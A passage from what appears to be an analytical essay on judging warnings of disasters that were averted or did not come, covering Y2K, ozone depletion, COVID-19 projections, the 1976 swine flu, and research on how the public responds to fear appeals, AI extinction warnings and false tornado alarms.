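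*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion, and Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* put British spending at about £20 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion to $500 billion.

When 2000 began, people reported hundreds of small Y2K faults but no serious disruption. Some credit-card companies charged customers twice, some Medicare payments arrived late and an American spy satellite system worked badly for a time. But places that had prepared little also had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British business group had advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Much of Eastern Europe had hardly tackled the problem, and surveys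 had found many small American businesses unready.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspapers before 1 January 2000 that the danger from the Y2K bug was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he concluded that people had wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K, including much of an estimated A$12 billion in Australia. He thought they should have followed the usual policy for software faults, which he called "fix on failure", except in a few critical systems.

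Quiggin also thought that events in 1999 had settled the matter. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to promote concern about the bug, expected about 35% of failures to come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so his best estimate was that there would be none in 2000, even without further repairs.

This goes a little too far. If the bug was going to cause ten independent critical failures, about 3.5 of them should have come in 1999, and the chance of seeing none that year was only about 1%. If it was going to cause three, the chance was about 27%. So a quiet 1999 was strong evidence against a wave of failures but weak evidence against two or three. It also came after the organisations with the most to lose had spent years on repairs.

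Defenders of the spending replied that the countries that prepared most had faced the most danger. The United States had a quarter of the world's computers, while many poorer countries ran their power and telephone systems on analogue equipment that did not use dates. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) added that people in developing countries were more used to coping with failures. If so, comparing countries that prepared more with those that prepared less would make preparation look useless, just as hospitals can look more dangerous than homes because they treat sicker people.

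Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He added that, on the usual account of the bug, countries with the oldest software should have suffered most. Anderson (1999) had noticed the same puzzle in *The Millennium Bug*, before 1 January 2000. He wrote that "they could not both be right" of British companies such as BT and Unilever, which were spending nine-figure sums, and their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, which had similar equipment but did nothing.

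The other reply was that late starters had benefited from work other people had paid for. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's response, gave the example of lifts. At first everyone assumed they might fail, but after about a year of testing, engineers found that they wouldn't, so anyone who started later could leave them alone. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations, reported that in 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 for each line of business software, and that automated tools later cut this to a few pennies.

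The Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of about 160. If the price of repairing a line of code fell from $1.50 to three cents, a late starter could do the same work for a fiftieth of the cost. Falling prices could therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it, and prices fell mainly for business software.

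Spillovers of this kind can make a comparison useless. An unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated town may never catch measles, but this doesn't show the vaccine was unnecessary. Quiggin's *Y2K*, which looks back after 25 years, describes the defenders' claim as "some form of herd immunity". He had already answered it in 2004, arguing that if engineers really had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, foreign countries couldn't have saved them much of the work. He added that if waiting and copying worked for Italy, Australia could have done the same.

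That is a good argument about Australia, but it doesn't work for the whole world, because somebody had to do the testing that others copied. Koskinen said that if everybody had waited until early 1999, the large banks would never have finished. But the early testers often found that the danger was small. This supports both paying for the tests and Quiggin's complaint about people who kept replacing harmless equipment after the results were known.

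Engineers could set a clock forward and see what happened, which was a better test than any comparison between countries. When Chrysler did this at one of its assembly plants in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out, and the system that recorded working hours failed. Thomas also describes tests at the food company Kraft on 832 small computers that controlled machinery. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or three or four computers, had a fault. Kraft counted all the faulty ones as critical, because it would have had to stop any production line it couldn't monitor.

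Other tests found fewer serious problems. In July 1998 Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable damage at 20%. Cambridge University then checked the systems in its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Staff found some faults, but none would have done serious harm even if ignored until January 2000. By December 1999 Anderson thought the risks to Britain were minor. The Senate committee reported that forecasters had expected 2 to 3% of the chips inside machinery to fail, until tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

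These results support Quiggin about lifts, laboratory equipment and ordinary offices, but they are much weaker evidence about the software that banks used to keep accounts. Anderson had worked in a bank whose new accounting package couldn't handle dates after 1999, so 180-day deposits would have failed 180 days before 2000, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The bank spent a great deal of money on repairs. No major bank seems to have left such a system alone, so we can't compare repaired systems with unrepaired ones.

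The people who decided what to spend on Y2K repairs had little reason to find out whether they were spending too much. As Quiggin points out, a manager who waited to fix systems until they failed would save his firm some money if he was right, but might face blame and a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who paid for every repair could credit his own foresight if nothing failed. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, thought federal spending must have been sensible because private firms had spent heavily too, and their boards wouldn't have permitted waste. But those boards feared lawsuits too. A firm could have tested whether such repairs were needed by leaving a random tenth of its harmless-looking systems unrepaired and counting the failures.

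### Modelling the world that people avoided

All countries share one ozone layer, so nobody could compare countries that protected it with countries that didn't. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that the threat had never been worth worrying about, since people no longer talked about it.

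In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) estimated what the Montreal Protocol had prevented. They used a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and climate to simulate ozone-destroying gases growing by 3% a year until 2065. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole lasted all year, and sunlight in a city such as Washington could burn skin in five minutes.

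In the simulation that *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009) describes, some of the ozone loss came suddenly. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed steady until about 2053, then fell almost to nothing by 2058 because the air there had cooled enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Anyone in that world who was reassured by decades of steady tropical readings would have been badly mistaken.

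The simulation's weak point is its very strict business-as-usual assumption that CFC production would keep growing by 3% a year. At that rate, production would increase tenfold between 1987 and 2065, even as sunlight came to burn people's skin in minutes. People would almost certainly have acted before 2065 without the 1987 treaty, as the United States did in 1978 when it banned most spray cans that used CFCs. The simulation is therefore a reasonable estimate of what stopping emissions achieved, but it overstates what the treaty achieved.

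A shorter simulation relies less on the assumption that people would not have acted later. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* estimates what would have happened by 2013 without the treaty. Earlier models generated their own weather, but this one used the weather that actually occurred, so a simulated year could be compared with the same year in the real world. The Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011.

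*Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) also checked the models against measurements, using ultraviolet readings from 17 sites between the Arctic and the South Pole. According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, a scientific review, the trends from 1996 to 2018 were small or indistinguishable from zero, as models with the treaty had predicted. Without the treaty, ultraviolet levels would have risen by 10 to 20% over much of the inhabited world.

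Roughly stable ultraviolet readings can't distinguish an averted disaster from an imaginary one, because someone who thought CFCs were harmless would also have expected them. The best evidence against the sceptic is the damage that was not averted. An ozone hole opened over Antarctica as chlorine built up, and it has begun to close as chlorine declines. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, a United Nations panel's update for 2020, reports that the recovery continues, although that spring brought the largest Arctic loss yet measured. Ozone loss varies with the weather from year to year, so the long-term trend matters more.

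No one can trust a model's estimate of averted damage until the model reproduces the damage that occurred. Even then, the model may leave out some effects. All-geo's *It's official*, a post on a geologists' blog, notes that Newman and colleagues didn't include the effect of the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, on sea temperature.

### Running the projection again

If a forecaster writes down her assumptions, someone can later replace them with the facts and rerun her model. Suppose she projected 100,000 deaths from an epidemic, assuming that 80% of people would accept a vaccine, but only 60% did and 150,000 people died. If her model gives 140,000 deaths with 60% entered, then 40,000 of her error came from the assumption about vaccination and 10,000 from the model.

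Imperial College's Report 9, published in March 2020, is the best-known forecast to examine in this way. Neil Ferguson's team estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about it. They assumed that each early case would infect 2.4 others, which leads to about 81% of the population catching the virus, and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. In a country of 65 million people, that comes to about 474,000 deaths, close to the estimate from their model, which treated each age group separately.

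Under the best mix of milder measures, in which the sick isolated themselves, their households quarantined and older people kept away from others, the team expected about half as many deaths, or around 250,000 in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. If governments also closed schools, kept everyone apart and brought the rules back whenever cases rose, most simulations gave thousands or tens of thousands of British deaths over two years.

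By March 2022, about 190,000 death certificates in the United Kingdom mentioned COVID-19. Critics compared this with the 510,000 deaths that Neil Ferguson's team had projected and called the projection a failure. But the team had projected that figure for an epidemic without controls or any spontaneous change in behaviour, which it had described as "unlikely". Ferguson's forecast for deaths under lockdown did fail, because it was too low. In late March 2020 he told members of Parliament that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with the lockdown in place, but more than twice that number died in the first wave.

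Investigators could check some of the assumptions behind the projection of 510,000 deaths separately. Antibody surveys in England in the summer of 2020 suggested that about 6% of adults had caught the virus and that it had killed about 0.9% of those infected outside care homes. Another Imperial team ran those surveys, but a national survey in Spain gave a similar death rate of 0.8 to 1.1%. So the virus was about as deadly as Ferguson's team had assumed, and the toll was lower largely because far fewer people had caught it.

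Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran Ferguson's program in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). They found that it would have forecast the first wave well if it had assumed that each early case infected about 3.5 others instead of 2.4. The most important wrong input had therefore made the epidemic look slower than it was, whereas critics alleged that the model exaggerated. The result isn't conclusive, because they chose the 3.5 after seeing the deaths, and a flexible model can fit many histories.

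Critics had a stronger case in Sweden. *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (Gardner et al., 2020) adapted Ferguson's approach to a country that never ordered a general lockdown. It projected at least 96,000 deaths by 1 July without any measures, and about 15% fewer, or some 82,000, under the policies Sweden had then. Sweden roughly kept to those policies, and about 5,500 people died, so a change in government policy can't explain the error. The model had greatly underestimated how far Swedes would avoid one another without an order.

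### How many deaths lockdowns averted

The same difficulty affects the argument about lockdowns. Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that the measures taken in eleven countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020. They compared the real epidemic with one in which the virus kept spreading at its original rate. Their model allowed the rate to change only when a government acted, so if people had started staying at home out of fear, it would have attributed the resulting drop in transmission to whichever rule came next. In Sweden it attributed the drop to a ban on large gatherings, which seemed to do little in other countries.

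Chin and colleagues (2021) applied another model from the same Imperial group to similar data, letting the spread depend on people's movements. The estimated benefit of lockdown shrank or disappeared. Their title, *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, is a fair summary, but the differing results don't show which model is right.

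Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile-phone records to compare visits to American businesses in nearby places under different rules. Visits fell by 60%, and legal orders explained only seven percentage points of that fall. Most of the response was voluntary, and warnings may well have prompted some of it.

In *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), Herby, Jonung and Hanke reached a far lower estimate than Flaxman's team. They reviewed studies that compared places with stricter and looser rules, and concluded that the lockdowns of spring 2020 had cut deaths by about 3%, or some 6,000 across Europe. Critics objected that they counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, left out studies based on epidemic models and relied heavily on a few papers.

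The estimates of 3.1 million and 6,000 differ about five-hundredfold, but much of the gap arises because they come from different questions. Flaxman and colleagues asked what would have happened if nobody had changed their behaviour. Herby and colleagues asked what effect stricter orders had beyond what frightened people were already doing. Only the first question bears on whether Ferguson's 510,000 was reasonable. A government choosing between advice and compulsion needs an answer to the second, and can't get it from the 510,000 figure.

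Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or almost half. It also thought that quicker action in the weeks before the lockdown might have made a compulsory one unnecessary.

### Separating a wrong assumption from a wrong model

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, planned for this problem from the start. It asks several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same written assumptions. For each round, the organisers usually create four scenarios by crossing two uncertainties, such as whether vaccination is fast or slow and whether a variant is more or less infectious.

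Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, examined nearly 1.8 million of these projections. They compared the assumptions with what had happened, excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over, and judged the models on the remaining weeks. This let them separate errors in the models from errors in the scenarios' assumptions.

The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average. During those weeks, a combined projection that preserved the teams' disagreements was more reliable than any single team's, and the real figures fell inside its ranges about as often as they should have. Conditional forecasts such as "40% if nothing changes" are seldom tested this way.

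Scoring projections only on the weeks when their assumptions held works only if the forecasters can't choose which weeks to drop. Otherwise, a team could blame the scenario for every miss and drop those weeks. Howerton and colleagues avoided this by dropping weeks based on the assumptions, regardless of what the projections had shown. But they didn't rerun every model with the true inputs, so they couldn't tell how much of the error in the dropped weeks came from the models. Someone must also decide how close to reality an assumption has to be for a week to count.

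### A pandemic that did not come

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 230 others at the base, but it never spread further. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, at a cost of about $135 million. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by mid-December, when officials stopped the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine appears to have caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

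Vaccination can't have prevented this pandemic, because the virus had vanished months before the first injection. We can tell from the dates alone that a response came too late to avert a danger, without a comparison or a model. Most other countries waited, and they had no pandemic either.

In 1977 Joseph Califano, health secretary in the new Carter administration, commissioned a study of what had gone wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, blamed experts who were too confident in theories based on thin evidence. They also thought officials had decided too much at once. The government could have made the vaccine and then waited to see whether the virus came back before injecting anyone, but in March it committed to both production and vaccination without deciding what evidence would make it reconsider.

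Neustadt and Fineberg also found that expert advisers would have put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but nobody in charge pressed them for a number. As the advice moved up through the government, officials stopped mentioning that the projected deaths depended on a pandemic happening. David Mathews, Ford's health secretary, wrote to the White House's budget office that "the projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". He was presenting a 1918-like death toll, conditional on an unlikely pandemic, as a flat prediction.

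The 1976 alarm was false in the sense that nothing would have happened without a response. That doesn't make 2 to 20% a bad estimate, since events with those probabilities usually don't occur. The inquiry could show only that officials mishandled the estimate.

The influenza pandemic of 2009 is harder to classify, because it did arrive. That July, British officials told hospitals to plan for up to 65,000 deaths, a figure they called a "reasonable worst case". The government spent about £1.2 billion on its response, and 457 people died. The official review by Deirdre Hine (2010) judged the response proportionate and effective. A parliamentary committee later complained that publicising the worst case had led to sensational reporting, and wanted the government to emphasise the most likely case. Britain's vaccine arrived only in October, so the virus's mildness explains the low toll better than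 the precautions do.

Some European politicians accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 flu pandemic and of hiding its advisers' links with drug companies. A 2011 review for the WHO, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, criticised the organization's secrecy but found no evidence of misconduct. An early death count can also make a warning look more exaggerated than it was. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but researchers in 2012 estimated the real number at between 150,000 and 575,000.

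### When the catastrophe can happen only once

No country can serve as a comparison for the extinction of humanity, because there would be no unaffected countries to compare it with. But a comparison can still measure one of the steps that leads to it. Suppose that fifty laboratories working on dangerous viruses accept inspections and have two leaks a year between them, while fifty similar ones refuse and have ten. If inspections caused the difference, they cut leaks by 80%. Every pandemic that starts in a laboratory begins with a leak, so the chance of a catastrophic one may have fallen by about as much. (It would have fallen by less if inspectors mostly prevent minor leaks and overlook the dangerous ones.)

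Modelling what would have happened without intervention can show that a one-off disaster was averted, if people understand the mechanism well enough. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 32 minutes. Dimorphos was no threat, but if astronomers ever deflect an asteroid that is, they will be able to calculate where it would have gone, so nobody could reasonably say the danger had been imaginary.

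The ozone models came close to that standard because some of the damage had already appeared. Models of the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war have weaker support because scientists can check them only against volcanic eruptions and smoke from large fires. People still dispute how AI would cause a catastrophe, so a model of the avoided catastrophe would mostly reflect its author's assumptions.

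Checking a projection by rerunning it requires outcomes to compare it with, and a catastrophe that didn't happen provides only one. A forecaster can get more outcomes by also projecting things that will happen whether or not the catastrophe does, such as how fast a virus spreads in animals or how many laboratories will order a restricted gene. She should write down what she assumes about the response to each. Suppose she projects fifty orders without new rules and twenty with them. If the rules are adopted and laboratories place twenty-two orders, her model has passed a small test. Passing many such tests would be some reason to trust her projection of the catastrophe, but only if the catastrophe would arise from the same causes.

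## How people take a conditional warning, and one that does not come true

Schubert and Dupuy both thought, without offering data, that people take an unconditional prediction of disaster more seriously than a conditional warning. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages, and weather services have decades of records of warnings that did not come true. Hardly any of this work was designed to compare a business-as-usual estimate with an all-things-considered one, so most of it is only indirect evidence on the question.

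### Whether people notice the condition

When a speaker doesn't say what a probability refers to, listeners interpret it for themselves. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about three in ten days like tomorrow. Only in New York did a majority give that answer, and many people elsewhere thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. New Yorkers had been hearing these forecasts since the 1960s, so practice may help, but people have little practice interpreting forecasts of extinction.

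People can forget a warning's condition even when it is stated. The officials who planned for swine flu in 1976 lost track of the condition, and so did President Trump when he attacked RCP8.5. These cases don't show how often ordinary readers make the same mistake, and few researchers seem to have tested that for climate or epidemic projections.

The closest thing to a test on AI is a survey of the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, led the discussion, and Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, after being told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

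Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40 to 60% range. AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, without the clause about companies, gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the clause may have pushed their audience's answers up. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, answered more than two years later, and picked from seven ranges instead of giving a number.

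The clause alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Someone who believed both figures, 50% if nobody intervenes and 5% overall, would have to think intervention at least 90% likely, even if it removed the danger completely. Some AI researchers may be that hopeful, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered.

After the talk the median moved up one range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. We can't tell from these answers whether anyone took the clause into account. Including it in a random half of the surveys would have shown that with almost no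 extra work.

### Fear with and without something to do

Public-health researchers have for decades studied one kind of conditional warning, the fear appeal, which describes the harm people will suffer if they don't do what it recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with a comparison group.

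On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would be closer to what it recommended about 58% of the time. The effect is modest, but it counts against the strongest version of Dupuy's claim, because people responded to warnings about harms they could avoid.

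The average effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 when it did not. An efficacy statement assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) had also concluded that strong fear works best alongside a strong efficacy message, and that fear can lead people to avoid the subject or resist the advice.

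A speaker who says "40% if nobody responds, 5% if we do" gives part of an efficacy statement, because people can learn from the second figure that a response would work. They can't learn that from "19%" or "40% if nothing changes". But listeners don't learn from any of these figures what they could do themselves, which is harder to supply for AI. A smoker can stop smoking, but a voter who fears superintelligence can do little more than sign something or write to a politician.

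Across 21 samples, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The average difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point additional fear makes no difference, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate gain or loss. The researchers varied how frightening the messages were, not the probability they stated.

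Persuading people that a harm could happen to them may also matter more than describing how bad it would be. Messages that emphasised only severity had no reliable effect on behaviour, while messages that emphasised only the reader's own risk had a barely reliable one. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be, so a campaigner probably gains little by dwelling on its severity.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which frightening people reliably made things worse, although some earlier reviewers had found such cases. The closest was messages that mention death and ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. Their average effect was −0.11, which could easily be chance. These experiments concerned habits such as risky driving, but an engineer asked by a campaigner to stop building AI may be in a similar position.

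Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that their comparisons between kinds of message are correlational, so the messages with efficacy statements may have worked better because of some other difference. Most of the experiments were about health, and only 13 samples concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those was 0.24, but hardly any evidence of this kind is about a danger that people can prevent only by acting together.

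### Hopeful and hopeless messages about the climate

Global warming is closer to that kind of danger, and researchers disagree about whether hope or gloom works better. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either its dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical of global warming after reading the dire ending. This gives some support to the idea that people reject warnings of a disaster with no way out, but the finding comes from part of a small sample.

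Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals*, found a different result. Across three experiments, people who read or watched an appeal with a pessimistic ending thought the risk was greater, but they didn't conclude that action was useless.

Hopeful messages may do the most harm when they suggest that others are already dealing with the problem. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, found that people who read about progress in cutting emissions felt less at risk and less motivated to help than people who read a gloomier account. This supports the worry that a low all-things-considered estimate could lead people to do less.

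The effect of a message also depends on what researchers measure. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. An alarming message raised the proportion of people willing to share climate information by about 12 percentage points, more than any other approach. But people who had read it did less of a tedious online task that paid for planting trees, and none of the eleven approaches increased how much of the task people did.

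### Messages about AI

Campaigners have begun to test warnings about AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, showed people four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

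Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should stop using extinction to engage the public. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. But when people must choose between messages, the results only rank the messages. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages would lead people to act or none would.

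Trippenbach and colleagues' point about death also fits poorly with the public-health experiments. In 89 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the message mentioned death, and these messages still worked on average. The theory that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on also failed several more specific tests in the same analysis. They acknowledge one awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with affecting opinion and policy. They attribute its effect to people still remembering Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has a comparable memory of AI.

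Extinction also came last in a British trial. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post, the campaign researchers at Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. They measured how willing people were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The researchers seem to have scaled the index so that the leading harm scored 100, so a score of 14 wouldn't mean that 14% of people would act.

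More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition, which is better evidence than a stated preference. Job losses came first in the American survey but did only moderately well here. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest this is because people care about their jobs but tend to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If so, a warning that names the people who could prevent the harm may work better than "there is a 10% chance", which gives a listener nobody to be angry with. That is a guess, since both tests compared harms and neither varied the wording of a warning.

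Campaigners can warn about both present harms and extinction. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August responded well to a story that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and then came to catastrophe. Dial tests record people's reactions moment by moment as they listen, but without a comparison group they can't show that the order of the story made the difference.

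Warnings about extinction don't seem to distract the public from present harms, though critics such as Kayser-Bril feared they would. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a research initiative in Zurich, people remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. But Kayser-Bril was mainly discussing politicians, who may be easier to distract.

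One experiment came close to comparing warnings that describe a response to the danger with warnings that don't. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises Johanna's master's research at Oxford, in which she randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing about AI. The others read an article about catastrophic risk that was frightening, hopeful, or frightening at first and hopeful later. The hopeful article described promising efforts to reduce the danger.

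The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the group that read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But all three articles increased support for regulating AI, and the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. Average support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, partly because they were more convinced that regulation would work.

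People who learned that a response was possible thought the danger was smaller but were no less willing to support regulation. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted the results claimed that hope creates more support for regulation than fear, which goes beyond what she found. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the results.

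In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation among 2,142 Americans in an experiment. These messages told people that AI was good for the environment. Johanna's hopeful article, which had a different effect, told them that a real danger could be controlled. A low all-things-considered estimate could leave people with either impression.

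### An experiment on the condition itself

No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to an AI warning that gives the risk "if nothing changes" with how they respond to one that gives it "all things considered". Researchers could test this using the earlier example of an invented researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 24% without new safeguards, 4% with strict rules and 10% overall.

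The experimenters would randomly assign people to five groups. The first would read that she is worried, with no figure. The second would read "there is a 10% chance", and the third "there is a 24% chance if companies and governments add nothing to today's safeguards". The fourth would read only "there is a 24% chance", as if a newspaper had dropped the condition. The fifth would read both conditional figures and her estimate of a 70% chance that governments adopt the rules.

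Everyone would then say what chance they think the researcher would bet on. If the third and fourth groups gave the same answer, people would be ignoring the condition. If the lower figure of 10% moved people more than the conditional 24%, that would support Schubert's suspicion. The fifth group would show whether it helps to tell people that a response would work.

The experimenters should also measure behaviour, such as whether participants sign a real petition or give up part of their payment to a campaign for inspections. If 10% of one group would sign and 13% of another, they would need nearly 1,800 people in each group, or about 9,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two weeks later they could ask participants what the researcher had said, since readers who understand a condition at first may later forget it.

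A second stage could test the prevention paradox. Participants would read that governments adopted the rules, ten years passed and nothing happened, and would then rate how accurate the researcher had been. If the groups that had read only one figure rated her lower than the group that had read all three, we would have evidence that stating the response in advance protects a warner's reputation. (The experimenters would have to tell people afterwards that the researcher was invented.)

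### What false alarms cost

Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings, because about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, after adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck.

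Those effects are large, about as large as the benefit of giving people more time to take shelter, so forecasters can't expect to save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms. But Simmons and Sutter studied casualties and didn't observe what people did when the sirens sounded. Areas with many false alarms might have more dangerous homes or more tornadoes at night in ways the analysis didn't fully capture.

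Survey results are mixed. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although they had little idea how common false alarms were there. Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

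Evidence from hurricanes also suggests that people forgive false alarms. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, interviewed people on the coast of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, including people whom officials had told to evacuate for a storm that hit somewhere else. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they left the next time. They thought more about the storm and their household's circumstances.

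In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled the rate of false alarms in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. Salting cost something, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Some groups got wrong advice more often than others.

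Very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. A program that almost never gives a false alarm will miss some real freezes. A slightly lower rate made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice, but giving them the probability of freezing helped them follow it and make good decisions. That is encouraging for forecasters who state a figure, since people who hear "30%" can see that the warning allowed for nothing happening. It isn't clear whether this would work for a danger whose outcome people can't see every night.

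In an earlier example, one false prophecy of doom halved people's belief in the next warning and so made a later disaster about 18% more likely. That figure is within the range Simmons and Sutter estimated for the increase in tornado deaths, but the increase they found came from a history of more frequent false alarms, and later studies suggest the effect may be smaller or absent. If tornadoes are any guide, a single false alarm probably reduces people's belief by much less than half.

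### Revised projections and expired deadlines

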